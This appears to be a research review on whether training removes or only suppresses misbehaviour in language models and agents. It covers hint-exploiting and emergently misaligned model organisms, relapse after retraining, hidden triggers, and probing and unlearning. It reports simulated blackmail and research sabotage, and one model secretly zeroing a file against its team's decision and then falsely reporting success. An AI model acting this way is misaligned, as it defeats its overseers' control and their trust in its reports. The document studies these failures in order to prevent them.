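One model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions, four-fifths of which came with a hint naming a wrong option. The hint might be a line of grading code or a claim that a Stanford professor had given the answer. They then took the questions the model answers correctly without a hint and measured how often it switched to the hinted answer when the hint appeared. This exploit rate was 26.1% before the fine-tuning and 70.3% after.

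The other organism misbehaves much more widely. Training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contain security flaws made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested expired medicines to a user who wrote that they felt bored. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

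The researchers then tried to train both faults away. They compared four main methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning on good answers. For the cheating model these were 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model has no known trigger to aim at, so it got 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus 4.6.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and earns more for the better ones.
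- Gradient ascent, which runs learning in reverse on the bad examples to make them less likely, while training on ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities.
- PEARL, their own method, which is reinforcement learning that also starts from answers that have already begun to go wrong.

In GPT-OSS-20B, supervised fine-tuning cut the exploit rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, reinforcement learning to 6.6% and PEARL to 2.0%. Gradient ascent cut it only to 44.7%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut the exploit rate to 0.6%, but the model then got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right. It still got 39.5% right when there was no hint, so it had learned to fail on hinted questions rather than answer them honestly. Similarly, a test of peacefulness that counts only attacks could pass an agent that works normally by itself but stops functioning as soon as a dispute begins.

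### Restraint that covers only the first words

PEARL is a response to a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues describe in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, just enough to begin a refusal. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal made it nearly as safe as a safety-trained model. But if a safety-trained model's answer starts another way, the model tends to continue much as it would have before the training.

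*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that internal signs that a model recognises harm can become clearer further into a harmful answer, so the model may have this information without using it to stop.

An agent's first move in a dispute corresponds to the first words of a reply. Peace training may teach a coding agent to ask politely when a rival takes its memory. But the training may never have covered what to do if the agent has already stopped one of the rival's programs, perhaps by accident.

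Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble covering such situations because of how it scores answers. In the version that He, Jiang and colleagues used, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets the weight

(r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward, μ is the average reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation. Once the model behaves well from the start, every attempt earns the same reward. There are no differences left to learn from, and the model never practises getting out of trouble.

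PEARL starts some of the model's training attempts partway through a bad answer. It first takes 50 samples per prompt from the faulty model and keeps the ones that misbehave. It then cuts each of these off at a random point and has the model in training continue from there, alongside its usual attempts from a clean start. Only the continuation is rewarded, and it is compared only with other continuations of the same beginning.

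Suppose the model continues a half-finished cheating answer four times. One continuation recovers and gives the right answer, earning a reward of +1, and the other three give the planted answer, earning −1 each. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery gets a weight of +1.73 and each cheating continuation gets −0.58. Training therefore makes recovery more likely in a situation that the model would now rarely reach on its own.

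### Retraining on the old fault

To see how long the suppression lasted, the researchers retrained the models on the same bad data that had caused the fault. The table shows the exploit rate of the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B. "Supervised, from bad starts" means fine-tuning on the same cut-off answers that PEARL uses, with a written correction for the model to copy.

| Suppression method | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
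|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Supervised, from bad starts | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

With three of the methods, retraining on 2,000 examples brought cheating back to about half its original level in only about 16 weight updates of 128 examples each. It looks as if training had only suppressed the strategy, but confirming this would require putting an ordinary model through the same short retraining, which the experiment didn't do. The cheating model was originally an ordinary model trained on these same 2,000 examples, but it went through them three times, in smaller batches, and He, Jiang and colleagues don't report how much it cheated after one pass. An ordinary model already follows 26.1% of hints, so it might have reached 35% just as quickly.

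PEARL did not always work best, and the best method for one model may be a poor choice for another. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had exploit rates of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less. The researchers attribute this to the supervised examples targeting the hints directly, but that can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of examples gave GPT-OSS-20B no such protection. Plain reinforcement learning failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving it with an exploit rate of 74.8%, unless a short round of supervised fine-tuning came first.

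The researchers did include an ordinary model as a control for the insecure-code model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after retraining on insecure code. In this experiment, reinforcement learning and PEARL both began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
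| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Supervised, from bad starts | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The ordinary model picked up the fault faster than any of the models that had once had it. It reached 13.3% after 2,000 examples, while the supervised model needed between 12,000 and 18,000 to reach the same level. This gives a relearning saving of between −5 and −8. A positive value would have suggested a stored habit.

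The suppressed models may have relearned the fault slowly because they had just had safety training, which the ordinary model had not. Their slow relearning therefore doesn't establish that training had removed the fault, since the old fault could still have been in place. Bouton found that slow relearning can be misleading in the same way in animals. A better control would be an ordinary model that gets the same safety training without ever having been misaligned.

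Some of PEARL's lead over reinforcement learning also comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. Both methods did better without the initial supervised round. After 18,000 examples, 3.2% of answers were bad with reinforcement learning and 0.1% with PEARL. PEARL makes three sets of attempts per prompt, so the model gets more practice. When the researchers gave reinforcement learning the same number of attempts, it ended with 12 bad answers in 800 (1.5%), compared with 1 for PEARL.

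The bad starting points therefore seem to help, but reinforcement learning alone explains most of the difference from supervised fine-tuning's 14.8%. Training the model to copy written corrections from the same starting points did little better than ordinary supervised training. The benefit may have come from the model practising how to recover on its own.

The earlier finding was that reinforcement learning tends to preserve what a model could already do, so we might have expected old faults to return more easily after it than after supervised training. In the cheating model, reinforcement learning suppressed the fault no more durably than supervised training did, and in the insecure-code model it was clearly better. How well a method preserves useful skills may therefore be a poor guide to how well it suppresses a fault.

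GPT-4o-mini provided both the training rewards and the evaluation scores, which could have favoured the methods that train on its scores. Other judge models ranked the methods in much the same order. Qwen3-235B, for example, judged 13.3% of answers misaligned after 18,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning, 6.5% with reinforcement learning and 0.5% with PEARL.

### Good behaviour on the test, bad behaviour elsewhere

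A fault can also reappear without any retraining if the earlier test left out the prompts that trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard open-ended questions. The rate rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, when the same questions included an instruction to write the answer as Python code, which made the prompt more like the insecure code data. The rate for GPT-4o without any of this training was zero.

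A rate of 0.41% is low, and the bad answers came mostly from two of the eight questions. The same rate would matter more in a group of agents that act many times a day. If 20 agents each made 50 independent decisions, and each decision had a 0.41% chance of being an attack, there would be a 98% chance of at least one attack.

The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad examples instead of putting the good ones last. When one-fifth of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. The trigger can also be a topic. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, a model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An agent trained on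 mostly peaceful projects and a few sabotaged ones might likewise turn hostile only in projects that resemble the sabotaged ones.

Some attempts at prevention have the same weakness. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model ties the behaviour to the instruction rather than adopting it generally. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction but nearly always did with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, apparently because the wording resembled the training instruction. A prompt that forbids sabotage is therefore worth testing, in case it triggers sabotage.

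Moving from chat to tool use can change the context even more. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in simulated work. The models' safety training had been mostly chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that where this training had gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned from general text, including stories about hostile AIs. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

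The obvious repair is to train on situations like the test. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, for example by sabotaging a competing AI's work. This makes their study one of the closest here to conflict between agents, although the rival exists only in the script. The results depended heavily on what the training examples contained:

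| Training examples | Misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Agent doesn't take the unethical option | 15% |
| Agent doesn't take it, and reasons about its values | about 3% |

Training on scenarios close to the test could stop the misbehaviour only in similar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Training on examples in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave better results on a broader assessment. For conflict, this suggests that developers should keep some kinds of dispute out of training, so that they can test the AI on disputes it hasn't seen.

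Newer models still misbehave in some tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent's team went ahead with an experiment despite its objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Only one other model interfered secretly, and it did so once. Most of the others sometimes stopped or changed the experiment but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would provoke misbehaviour, partly by testing them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these figures don't measure how often it happens in normal use. They show that an agent can turn to sabotage over a disagreement, even when it has no rival and nothing to win.

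### Safety training that lasted

There is also good evidence that suppression can last, at least when the later training is unrelated to the fault. He, Jiang and colleagues trained their suppressed models on 6,000 worked solutions to maths and coding problems. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating roughly doubled, to 11.1% in the model suppressed with supervised fine-tuning, 12.4% with reinforcement learning and 4.1% with PEARL. All three were still well below the ordinary model's 26.1%. The broad misbehaviour from insecure code didn't come back, and in the supervised model it fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

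*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) makes the strongest case that restraint lasts in agents. Plaut tested four open models on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but risky. In one, a user asked the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the records. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount instead.

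Plaut had expected to find models that started out safe and became less so with further training. But all the open models scored poorly on safety from the beginning, because they tended to act before finding out what they needed to know. He therefore trained them for safety himself and then trained them again for helpfulness. Both stages used direct preference optimization, which shows the model pairs of outcomes and makes the preferred one more likely. He measured how much of the safety survived as

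persistence = (safety then helpfulness − helpfulness only) / (safety only − helpfulness only),

where each term is the safety score of a model with that training. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.5 and safety training alone 2.5, a model with both that scored 2.34 would have a persistence of 84%. That was the average Plaut found. The results for individual models ranged from 64% to about 100%.

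By contrast, when safety training came second, it erased nearly all the gains from earlier helpfulness training. So models don't simply retain whatever they learn first, as Bouton's account of animals might suggest they would.

One possible explanation is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, since Plaut used the safety-trained model as the reference in the second stage. But he points out that the same penalty applied in the first stage, which still changed the models much more. The penalty also doesn't explain why helpfulness failed to last. He suggests that safe behaviour may already be close to the best nearby solution for helpfulness. He also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak, in which case it would have done little to undo the safety training.

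Plaut's results are also better evidence about agents later trained on ordinary office work than about agents later trained to compete. In his data, an outcome's helpfulness score had almost no correlation with its safety score, so the second stage of training didn't consistently reward unsafe acts. Training agents to beat a rival could consistently reward such acts if sabotage helps them win.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that safety gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, and grew. The gains came from training a small Claude model on documents about the character and values Anthropic wants it to have. But the later training used tasks that also targeted harmlessness. This result is useful to a developer who controls the whole training process, but it doesn't show what later training with a different aim would do.

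In a less encouraging result, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of agents doing harmless work with tools. The model's rate of leaking information rose from 4.6% to 11.0% when Claude had generated the examples and to 15.5% when Gemini had, with the same instructions and tasks. Blackmail stayed close to zero, so ordinary training weakened the restraint on leaking but not on blackmail. A developer who checks only for deleted files after an update could miss that agents have started to withhold results or spy on each other.

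Earlier safety training may also offer little protection once a model is trained on bad data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the standard GPT-4o with a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, both became misaligned to a similar degree. By contrast, in the experiment by He, Jiang and colleagues, just 500 safety examples roughly halved the rate of misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Those examples covered the same kind of open-ended questions as the test and came right before the bad data, which may be why they helped more.

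### What a test with several agents would need

None of these studies trained agents out of conflict and then had them compete. Competitive training falls between the tested cases of retraining on the old bad data and training on maths problems. It may reward sabotage, which maths problems don't, but it doesn't show an agent how to sabotage, as the old data would.

PEARL suggests how to prepare agents for such a test. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one Python program, researchers could save the state of all the machines at random moments during a fight and start training from those states. Some training runs would begin just after a rival had stopped the agent's program. Others would begin after the agent had locked everyone else out, or had agreed to a truce while a script it had left behind was still deleting files. Starting from a written record of the fight wouldn't be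 enough, because a rival's harmful code keeps running whatever the agent writes next.

As in PEARL, the reward should depend only on what the agent does after the saved moment, such as restoring access or removing its own harmful code. It should also count progress on the task, or the agent could score well by giving up. An agent might score higher in one attempt than in another just because its rival happened to be more forgiving, so the rivals' weights should stay frozen and each starting point should have many attempts. Some rivals should accept a truce and others should keep attacking. If all of them accepted a truce easily, training could produce agents that cooperate unconditionally, which defectors can exploit.

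The trained agents would then need several kinds of retraining, with separate copies for each:

| Further training | What a return of sabotage would mean |
|---|---|
| Recordings of the old sabotage | The strategy can be taught again; the speed shows whether anything was left of it |
| Ordinary coding tasks, each agent alone | The old strategy has probably come back, since nothing in the training shows or rewards it |
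| Competition in which sabotage is impossible | Learning to compete has weakened the restraint |
| Competition in which sabotage pays | Either the old strategy has come back or the agents have rediscovered it |

Each kind of retraining needs a control that went through the same peace training but never learned to sabotage. In the last row, comparison with the control is the only way to tell whether an old strategy has returned or the system has learned a new one.

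The test also has to be large enough to catch rare attacks. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, and an agent that still commits sabotage in 1% of episodes would have a 30% chance of completing all of them without an attack. Some episodes should closely resemble the original fight, including its programming language and task wording, because Dubiński and colleagues found the leftover misbehaviour in prompts that looked like the old training data.

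## Is a suppressed behaviour still stored in the network, and does it ever disappear?

Retraining a model on its old fault shows how quickly the fault returns, but not what the network had kept. To look for a stored trace, researchers either read the network's internal activity with a probe or measure how much faster the model relearns than a control. Nearly all of this work concerns facts, memorised text and artificial languages in single models, so it is better evidence about how networks forget than about conflict between agents.

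### What a probe can read

A linear probe sorts inputs into two kinds using a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Its success on the inputs used to fit it means little, because a layer has so many activations that a probe can separate almost any two small sets of texts.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested their probes on passages that were not used to fit them. They paired each text that a model can recite, such as the opening of a standard software licence, with an unfamiliar passage they wrote in the same style. Because some of a probe's success could come from wording alone, they also measured how well it separates two unfamiliar versions. Averaged over the layers, probes were better at telling memorised text from unfamiliar text than at telling two unfamiliar versions apart, by 35 percentage points in Pythia-70M, 19 in GPT-2 Medium and 30 in Mistral-7B.

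Memorisation doesn't account for all of that. An untrained version of Pythia-70M, with random weights, still showed a difference of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model on the same passages. The two models diverged only in the deeper layers, and in the last layer the difference was 24 points in the trained model and −4 in the random one. A probe for conflict would need the same check on an agent that had never learned conflict strategies.

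Rupa and Andy then applied four published unlearning methods to Pythia-70M. Afterwards, a probe of the last layer was still right 86% to 93% of the time, but this isn't clearly better than chance, so it doesn't establish that the text was still in the network. They had only seven pairs of passages, and with so few, a probe fitted to randomly shuffled labels reaches 93% in its best layer about one time in twenty.

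The evidence is stronger in a much smaller network trained to recite nine secrets. Editing the weights that held the secrets cut the probability of reciting them from 98% to under 0.01%, but the probe still classified every case correctly. Training the network to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets also stopped it reciting them, with almost no loss of its other abilities. The two networks then behaved almost identically but still differed internally, since a probe was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 66% on the one it imitated.

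A probe's score can also make information seem erased when it is still in the network. Rupa and Andy devised a training method that targets whatever the probe reads. Afterwards, a new probe of Pythia's last layer got every passage wrong. Complete erasure would give a score near 50%, not 0%. At 0%, the information is still there, because swapping the probe's two answers would make it right every time.

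A probe can correctly detect something in a network that has little effect on behaviour. In Pythia's fourth layer, removing the direction of activity that the probe relied on lowered the memorisation signal from 64 points to 16. The model still recited, and the average probability of each recited token fell by at most 11%. The probe had found something that accompanied memorisation but that recitation hardly depended on.

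### Savings beyond a head start

Relearning savings come closer to what a developer wants to know, because they measure what the stored trace can still do. But they are easy to overestimate when some of the old behaviour remains. Zhou (2026) presents a careful way to handle this problem in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*.

Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Some copies of the model learned this fact. Control copies saw the words "Myrorak" and "zoridium" only in separate sentences. A third group learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old ones, and finally taught them all the correct answers.

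When this reteaching began, the copies that had once learned a fact still favoured the right answer more than the controls did, by about 0.4 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the right answer against seven alternatives). If Zhou had simply timed how soon each copy reached a target level, this head start would have counted as faster learning. He instead measured each copy's gain from its own starting point:

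saving = gain of the copy that had learned the fact − gain of the control.

The saving averaged 0.18 over the first 16 updates, less than half the head start, and was positive in all three training runs.

Subtracting the starting level isn't always enough, because the speed of learning can also depend on that level, as it did in the policy-gradient example, where the agents had no hidden memory. Zhou therefore also compared copies at matching starting levels and found a saving of between 0.22 and 0.26, so the head start doesn't seem to explain the saving.

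Copies that had once learned a fact needed about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn it, a saving of 18% on the nearly four updates needed to teach an entirely new fact. Copies that had learned a wrong answer showed no advantage over the controls. This suggests that practice with questions about Myrorak didn't cause the saving, although the wrong answer may also have interfered with learning.

The saving stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 at checkpoints from step 50 to step 250, while the remaining advantage in behaviour shrank and then partly recovered. The model's behaviour was therefore a poor guide to how much it had kept. Zhou could make the behavioural advantage almost vanish only with training so harsh that the model stopped working, so the result covers only partial forgetting.

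The same correction matters for conflict. Suppose a reformed agent still commits sabotage in 2% of disputes and the control never does. If the reformed agent relapses sooner, that remaining 2% will account for some of the difference, and only the rest is evidence of a hidden trace.

### A feature below its threshold

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studied a network small enough to trace how it keeps a feature that no longer appears in its output. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 16, so the features have to share those numbers. In the main experiment, features A and B pushed the four numbers in exactly opposite directions, so deleting B's direction would also have deleted A's.

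The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B while it went on reporting the rest. At first they kept the compression stage fixed. Each output has the form

max(0, score + bias),

so training could silence B by making the sum negative, even when the score still responded to B. When the researchers put the bias back to its old value, and changed nothing else, B became partly detectable again. The chance that an input with B produced a higher output than one without it rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 82%. With the alarm set to go off on about 1% of inputs without B, it caught 36% of those with B.

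Another repair, which ignored the minus sign on negative sums, did not restore the detector. It only strengthened the network's output for B when just A was present. Making a peaceful agent attack everybody would be equally poor evidence of a stored strategy. The attacks would count as recovery only if they returned in the situations where the agent used to make them, and not in others.

Keeping the compression stage fixed guaranteed that B's signal would survive there. When the researchers let that stage train at the same speed as the rest, the signal shrank to about 1% of its original strength. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and a simple probe did little better than chance. Given a random pair of inputs, one with B and one without, a more flexible classifier still ranked them correctly 72% of the time, but it could no longer tell them apart after a small amount of noise was added.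 When a probe fails to find a signal, the probe may therefore just be too simple.

B's signal shrank about as much without training against B, when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. The signal disturbed those outputs, and training reduced the disturbance. When the researchers left B out of the inputs, its signal kept its full strength.

Samanta and colleagues warn that their results don't establish that unlearning in language models works the same way. Their network is tiny, its features are independent of each other, and the repair needs the old bias from a saved copy.

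### Fast suppression and slow erasure

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives the clearest evidence that suppression can turn into removal. Its experiments used an artificial language, which made it possible to track both a network's output and its remaining comprehension through very long fine-tuning.

Every sequence in this language starts as a single symbol and grows in four rounds to 16 tokens. In each round, every symbol is replaced by a pair of symbols, chosen at random from its six synonymous pairs. No pair stands for two different symbols, so a sequence can be read in only one way. The researchers trained a network with 12.6 million weights on the full language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol, without penalising the other three.

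They tracked three things:

- how often the network used deleted pairs in its own writing;
- how much its internal activity changed when they swapped a kept pair in the input for a deleted synonym;
- how well it predicted the next token after a text full of deleted pairs.

Deleted pairs soon fell from half of the network's choices to almost none. This happened first at the lowest level, where pairs turn directly into tokens, and each level up took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Yet internally the network still treated the deleted pairs as synonyms of the kept ones, and it still used them to make predictions. When it was given a text with deleted pairs to continue, nearly everything it added followed the kept rules, so a tester who only varied the prompt could have concluded that the deleted rules were gone. The synonym treatment and the predictions began to deteriorate at about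 the same time, only after fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer.

The researchers explain the two speeds by how the weights move. Fine-tuning pushes consistently against writing the deleted pairs, so after t steps at learning rate η, a weight has moved a distance of about ηt. Nothing pushes consistently for or against understanding them. The weights behind that understanding move only because each batch of training data differs a little from the next. Such random steps partly cancel out and cover a distance of only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

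- about d/η for a consistent push;
- about (d/η)² for random drift.

If this is right, tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and erasure nine times as fast. Results at three learning rates fitted the prediction. In another test, the researchers stopped the training from further lowering the probability of tokens that were already improbable enough. The use of deleted pairs then levelled off at a small value, but the internal trace decayed on the same schedule as before.

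They also took copies of the network from different points in the fine-tuning, retrained them on the full language, and compared them with a new network with random weights. The table shows which networks learned to use the deleted pairs sooner.

| Start of retraining | Lowest level | Two middle levels | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output suppressed, trace intact | New network | Old network | Old network |
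| Trace lost | New network | New network | Old network |

While the trace was intact, the old network learned every level except the lowest much faster than a new network did, with the largest lead at the top level. The lowest level was an exception because a new network learns it within very few steps, while the old one first has to undo the suppression. Once the trace had faded, the old network was faster only at the top level.

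This is close to removal as defined here, but the retraining test used a single training run and a loose control. A network that had learned only the kept pairs would have been a better control. The old network still knew half of the language, which inflates its early lead but makes the later loss of that lead stronger evidence of removal. However, relearning had already begun to slow while the trace was intact, because the suppression kept getting deeper. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of erasure here than the fading of the trace itself.

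The researchers found a similar pattern in natural language. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal handling of French deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately if they reintroduced it before this deterioration, but relearning was significantly harder if they waited. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two models that write computer code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, this delay between suppression and erasure appeared only in some cases. It is therefore uncertain when, or whether, ordinary fine-tuning erases a behaviour from a large model.

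Training choices can change when the trace disappears. Pulling the weights back towards their original values kept the trace for longer or, if the pull was strong enough, for the whole run, although the behaviour stayed suppressed in the output. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, could make the trace disappear sooner. A developer who keeps a model close to its earlier version to protect useful skills might therefore also preserve the trace of an old attack. But the usual reference-model penalty acts on output probabilities rather than weights, so it may not have the same effect.

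The experiments don't show that long enough peaceful training will erase a conflict strategy, because the deleted pairs were completely absent from the fine-tuning data, even as input. An agent that meets hostile rivals during peace training still has a use for recognising attacks, and it needs the command that stops a process for its own hung jobs. Random drift would probably leave both abilities intact, because training would keep correcting any damage. Drift might wear away the habit of using that command against a rival, but it could equally wear away useful skills that the agent doesn't practise. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, so erasure could proceed differently under reinforcement learning.

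### Which later training brings erased text back

Harmless training can revive a trace that has not yet faded, and the form of that training can matter more than its topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, started from a version of Llama-2-7b that had learned about 200 fictional authors, and used three unlearning methods to make it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other asked for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

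The full-name questions were better at bringing back the forgotten names with every unlearning method tested. This is surprising because the other questions could contain the forgotten name itself, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the other questions restored nothing even with many updates, while the full-name questions needed only a few.

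Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed the standard wording of the answers ("The full name of the author is...") more than the names. When training restored that wording, the models produced the names again. When the questions were paraphrased in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 unlearning steps. They also report that models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable to this relapse than unlearned models. This is a concern for peace training, which usually resembles refusal training more than unlearning.

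Training on unrelated text can also restore unlearned knowledge. The researchers re-examined a benchmark in which models had unlearned facts about Harry Potter. They gave each kind of later training the same number of steps and compared the best results. Meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. They attribute this to similarity of form, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. That measure is crude, and both texts scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is at least as plausible that the suppression was so fragile that almost any further training weakened it.

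If the same holds for agents, a coding agent trained not to terminate its rivals' processes could start doing so again after harmless training on terminating its own, because the commands look the same. Training against conflict that covers many commands and many descriptions of a dispute might protect against this, as paraphrasing did for the names.

### Models that never learned the behaviour

Another way to avoid a stored trace is to filter the material out of the pretraining text, so the model never learns it. Such a model would also be the best control for the tests above. The network that never memorised the nine secrets is a small example of such a control, and its 66% is the baseline needed to judge the 92% in the network trained to imitate it.

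Filtering conflict out of the training data would be much harder than filtering out nine secrets. Betrayal and sabotage appear throughout history, fiction and the news, and security manuals describe attacks so that readers can prevent them. A model that had read none of this might be worse at noticing when another agent was obstructing it. A narrower step would be to remove only stories about hostile AIs. This would test whether, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect, models fall back on such stories where their safety training has gaps.

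Filtering the training data also leaves incentives unchanged, so a filtered language model could still rediscover sabotage. Filtering may therefore be more useful as an experimental control than as a safeguard. If a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same design sabotaged rivals equally often, the unfiltered model's sabotage was probably not caused by what it had read about sabotage.

### A trace of conflict is not a tendency to fight

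Little is known about internal features for aggression or defection in multi-agent systems. The conflict experiments described earlier mostly measured what agents did or what they wrote in their reasoning, not the activity inside their networks. If researchers did find a feature for betrayal in a peaceful agent, they would still have to work out what it stood for. It could mean that:

- the situation is one in which betrayal is possible;
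- the partner has just defected;
- the agent itself could gain by defecting;
- the agent is about to defect.

Only the last is a tendency to fight. An agent may need to represent the others to avoid a conflict or protect itself in one. For example, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that describes an arrest and has the player choose whether to confess would probably activate features for crime and deception whichever move the player made.

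The Gathering agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues built has a network that estimates how cooperative its partner is. A probe of that network should be able to detect a hostile partner, even though two of these agents cooperate fully with each other. Erasing the estimate would leave the agent unable to tell a cooperator from a defector and wouldn't make it any more peaceful.

To find a tendency to attack, researchers would need to compare moments when the partner has done the same thing but the agent goes on to attack in only some cases. A probe that predicts the agent's next move in new disputes of this kind is detecting more than the situation. The memorised licences showed that a model may hardly use what a probe detects, so researchers could then weaken the feature the probe found and see whether attacks become rarer. They would also need to check that the agent could still recognise an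 attack and stop its own hung jobs.

An agent that has been through peace training no longer attacks, so it provides no examples for fitting the probe. Researchers could fit the probe on a copy saved before the training, but the training may have changed how the network encodes the tendency to attack, so a low reading wouldn't prove that the tendency had gone. They could check by briefly retraining the peaceful agent on the old conflict alongside a control that was never hostile, and applying Zhou's correction for any difference in how often the two attack at the start.
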